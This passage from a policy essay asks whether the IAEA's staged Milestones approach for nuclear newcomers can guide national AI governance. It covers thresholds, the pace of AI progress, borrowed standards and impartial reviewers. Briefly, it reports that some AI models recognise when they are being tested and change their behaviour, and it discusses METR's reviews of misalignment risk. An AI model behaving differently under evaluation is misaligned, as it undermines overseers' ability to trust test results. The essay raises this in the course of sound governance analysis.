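The country would have the least to copy when making these replacements. A nuclear newcomer can start from the IAEA's safety standards and the exporting country's regulations. For AI, the World Internet Conference points out that evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different risk categories, benchmarks or simulated attacks. In Stage 2, the staff might therefore fail to reproduce a foreign result even if both teams were competent. They would have to find out why the results differed before a minister could rely on either.

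## Whether the argument from nuclear power to AI holds

A government that prepared for AI in stages like these would be relying on an argument by analogy. The argument has five premises:

1. The Milestones approach works for nuclear power.
2. A country that takes up AI crosses a threshold it can prepare for.
3. The country has time to prepare.
4. It can borrow proven designs and agreed standards.
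5. Someone impartial can review whether it is ready.

The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. A country could work through the stages without an outside reviewer, for example, but stages make little sense unless they lead up to a threshold.

### The record in nuclear power

Two countries went from newcomer to operator under the approach in 2020. The United Arab Emirates connected its first reactor to the grid that August, and Belarus followed in November. Haddad (2025), in *Developing National Nuclear Infrastructure*, counted another 37 newcomers in August 2025, of which 23 were still deciding and 14 had decided to build. One of the 14, Bangladesh, connected its first reactor on 17 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026), with a ten-month trial run still to come.

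The Emirates are the usual success story. Eid (2025), in *The UAE is a successful non-proliferation model for nuclear newcomers*, reports that four reactors supply almost a quarter of the country's electricity. Eid praises the separate regulator, which has its own budget, and the government's decision to publish its INIR report. But the programme still relies on foreign workers and training, which a less wealthy country might struggle to pay for. The Emirates also departed from the IAEA's order by signing the reactor contract in December 2009, before the 2011 review of whether they were ready to negotiate one.

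Belarus had its first review in 2012, and its plant is still in dispute. The plant stands about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. Lithuania considers it unsafe and stopped buying electricity from Belarus when the first reactor started up. In 2016 builders dropped a reactor vessel, which the Russian contractor later replaced. In 2019 the parties to the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental harm across borders, found that Belarus had not complied with it when choosing the site. Belarus maintains that the plant meets international standards. European nuclear regulators gave it a broadly positive review in 2018 but recommended improvements.

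An INIR mission could not have settled this dispute, because INIR missions do not certify that a plant is safe, and Lithuania had no way to request one.

Viet Nam had IAEA reviews in 2009 and 2012 and a follow-up in 2014, then stopped its nuclear power project in 2016. It restarted the project in 2024, and an IAEA team did another Phase 2 review from 1 to 11 December 2025. According to the IAEA, the team found good practices in financing and procurement but recommended more work on the legal framework, staffing, waste strategy and coordination. A country is free to decide against nuclear power, so the halt is not evidence against the approach. But Viet Nam needed a second Phase 2 review 13 years after the first, which suggests that a country cannot keep this kind of capacity while its project is stopped. An AI institute would probably lose its capacity faster, because good testers can easily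 find other jobs.

None of this shows that the Milestones approach caused the successes, because there is no comparison group. Countries that invite reviews may be more serious and might have done well anyway. The approach is also not strictly necessary, since South Korea, whose companies built the Emirati plant, had its first reactor running in the late 1970s, about 30 years before the first edition of the guide.

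Only three newcomers have generated electricity so far, too few for a statistical comparison. The IAEA could still check whether newcomers that carried out their action plans had fewer delays than those that fell behind. For now, the record supports the weaker claim that reviewing countries against a common list reveals missing budgets, laws and staff early enough to do something about them. That is a good reason to borrow the list, but not to delay a useful AI measure for years just to keep the steps in order.

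### A threshold to prepare for

A country has no reactor until it decides to build one, so it can set up its regulator first. But people can use a foreign AI model on their phones, or download one and run it themselves, before any ministry has discussed AI.

Afina and Lewis (2023) made a related objection in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, so governments can control the weapons by controlling the materials. AI is harder to contain because it is mostly software with many uses, and open models add to the difficulty. Afina and Lewis argued mainly against an international agency with inspectors, and a national regulator can regulate how a technology is used without containing it. But their point about how AI spreads does count against a threshold.

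AI systems can also change after a country approves them, while a reactor that has passed its review stays much the same. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of other companies training a released model further on their own data. A country may therefore end up using a different system from the one it approved.

The best reply is that governments still decide what their ministries buy, whether to permit large data centres, and whether to fund or license the training of models at home. Procurement is probably the most useful of the three for a country that only imports AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes procurement as a tool that the US government fully controls and can use without new authority. The paper comments on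 OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal AI law, which would bar agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation.

Khan sees two problems with this rule. No recognized evaluation exists yet, and the rule could leave the government buying from a short list of established companies. Both problems would be worse for a small country, which has less influence over what companies submit for testing.

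So the second premise holds for public services and large facilities but fails for private use. For private use, Lithuania may be a better nuclear comparison than Belarus. Lithuania did not choose to have a reactor 50 kilometres from its capital and could not inspect or close it. It could refuse the electricity, and it handed out iodine tablets to people living near the border. Similarly, a country whose citizens use foreign models controls little beyond its own purchases and emergency plans.

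A nuclear regulator needs its emergency staff and equipment before fuel arrives on site. AI systems are already in use, so the hypothetical middle-income country should open its incident desk in Stage 1, even if two people run it at first, and leave only the power to suspend public systems for Stage 3.

### Time to prepare

The IAEA expects a first nuclear plant to take about 10–15 years. By contrast, Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model in October 2026, about two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Carbon looked like a large leap.

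METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, provides a better measure of the pace of AI progress. It rates each task by how long a person takes to do it, then checks which tasks the models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. If that continued through a three-year Stage 2, the length would double nine times, growing about 500-fold.

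That extrapolation is crude. Progress has been fastest in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. But an institute that spent three years learning to test the models of 2026 would still face very different ones at the end. They might also be harder to test, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment et al., 2026) reports that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

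The usual reply, that milestones set an order and not a speed, is correct. Much of the nuclear timetable is also construction, which an AI institute can skip. In about three years, the British institute has published evaluation reports and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. But Britain could draw on a large pool of AI researchers, which most newcomers lack. For them, the seven years that INSAG allows for building a nuclear regulator's competence may be a more realistic timescale.

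I don't think the reply is complete, though, because putting milestones in order only helps if they stay met. A nuclear regulator can use its knowledge of a reactor design for decades, but reproducing a foreign evaluation of today's AI models is much weaker evidence that a team can evaluate next year's. Some AI milestones would therefore need an expiry date. For instance, the staff might repeat the Stage 2 test every year, and the government would treat a failure as a reason to pause new approvals.

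Khan's paper makes the clearest case that order matters even when time is short. Khan argues that OpenAI's plan, though written as a list of obligations, is a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The plan would require companies to evaluate severe risks, submit to audits and have their most capable models tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. These duties depend on test methods, definitions and qualified auditors that do not yet exist. Congress could quickly pass other parts of the plan, above all the clause that would override state laws on the same risks.

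The danger is that Congress passes the quick parts first. California's law on frontier models is already in force, with penalties. If a federal law displaced it before CAISI was ready, companies would be released from the old rules before the new ones worked. Definitions alone could take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

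Another clause in the plan would widen the gap by letting a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for testing it. The testing requirement would then be weakest when the testers were most overworked. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. A newcomer should be especially wary of automatic approval, since its institute will often miss deadlines in the early years.

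INIR teams saw the same pattern when plant projects moved ahead of the infrastructure around them. But Khan's worry is mostly about a law that removes existing protection, which a country with no AI rules does not have. Some quick measures are safe to take early because they don't depend on anything else. Khan considers transparency requirements and whistleblower protection the easiest parts of the plan to implement, since templates for both already exist. A newcomer could reasonably pass these in its first year and delay anything that relies on tests it cannot yet run.

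### Designs and standards to borrow

No frontier AI model comes with an equivalent of the reference plant for a country new to nuclear power. The closest substitute is probably the developer's own risk report together with an outside review of it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example. In one section, Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that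 its methods would detect a higher risk.

A newcomer country can use the review of a reference plant because the regulator licensed that reactor for safety features that later plants of the same design will share. It could not rely in the same way on a finding that an AI model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, since that finding no longer applies when a more capable model comes out.

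The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, although it did neither. METR had much more access when it examined another section, on the risks of AI automating AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk had been low, but they thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A small institute that relied on such thresholds would have to decide whose assessment to accept.

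AI also lacks agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that the field needs to produce much more public evidence before it can discuss standards. The European standards bodies responsible for turning the AI Act into technical requirements have repeatedly missed their deadlines.

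Part of the difficulty is technical. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* explains, nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas an AI test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in one study, and change their behaviour. More staff and money would not fully solve either problem.

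The fourth premise holds better outside frontier AI. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most use narrow models whose performance reviewers can still assess. A health ministry buying software that reads chest X-rays can look for an authorized product, study the public summary of the FDA's decision, and test the product under conditions that differ locally, such as the patients and scanners. A nuclear regulator uses a reference plant in much the same way. The FDA also lets manufacturers specify in advance which changes they may make without a new authorization, which partly addresses the problem of systems that change after approval. But by early 2025 it had not authorized any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

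Foreign assessments of frontier models can be easier to reuse than those of reactors, because a newcomer's reactor never stands on the same site as its reference plant. If a company serves the same version of a model everywhere, a foreign institute's results on general capabilities should apply directly to the model the newcomer's ministry is buying. The supplier would have to tell the ministry which version it is using and when that version changes. A procurement contract can require this even if no law does.

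A newcomer country can therefore borrow quite a lot for narrow systems. For frontier models, it can borrow test results and software, but not a settled judgement that a model is safe enough.

### An impartial reviewer

Although the IAEA promotes nuclear power, its reviews are useful because it has a published method and permanent staff, and does not sell reactors. An AI reviewer would need to meet roughly the same conditions.

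Like an INIR team, an AI peer reviewer would review institutions, so it would not need access to secret models, which makes its job easier than METR's. Confidentiality could still be an obstacle when it asked to see how the national institute had tested a company's model. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The reviewer should agree with the host government beforehand on who may remove what from its report, and should disclose any removals there.

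Readiness reviews have at least three possible hosts. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 as a forum where governments and others can exchange experience. Every country can take part, so a newcomer would not have to ask a group of richer states for help. But the Dialogue is a series of meetings and has no team of reviewers. Kerry and colleagues, writing before the Assembly created it, expected deep cooperation between the United States and China in UN bodies to be limited, and argued that broader groups of countries have less common ground. Such divisions matter less for readiness reviews than for binding rules, because a country can invite a review without agreement among the great powers.

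The network of AI safety institutes has the opposite strengths. Its members employ people who have tested frontier models and built an institute from nothing. OpenAI's plan suggests that the network could develop shared methods and eventually help governments assess whether agreed safeguards are working. But its membership is narrow, and it has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. Some members would also be poorly placed to judge independence. The British institute, for example, has no basis in legislation, and its mandate changed twice in its first 15 months.

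Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the newest candidate and the hardest to assess. The British government announced on 30 November 2026 that it would seek the agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Readiness reviews could fit under independent checks, but the government has not proposed them. Most of the countries that would need a review are outside the G20, although the African Union is a member.

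The network looks like the best source of reviewers, and the UN looks like the best place for a country to send its request. The team could be small. The IAEA sent ten people to Viet Nam, seven from its own staff and three from Brazil, Bulgaria and the United Kingdom. The network could probably find three experts for a visit of that length. The seven permanent staff are harder to replace, because they know the method and have seen other countries make the same mistakes. A sponsor could start by paying for two or three such people and a trial review of one volunteer country, and publish the results before anyone negotiates a larger scheme.
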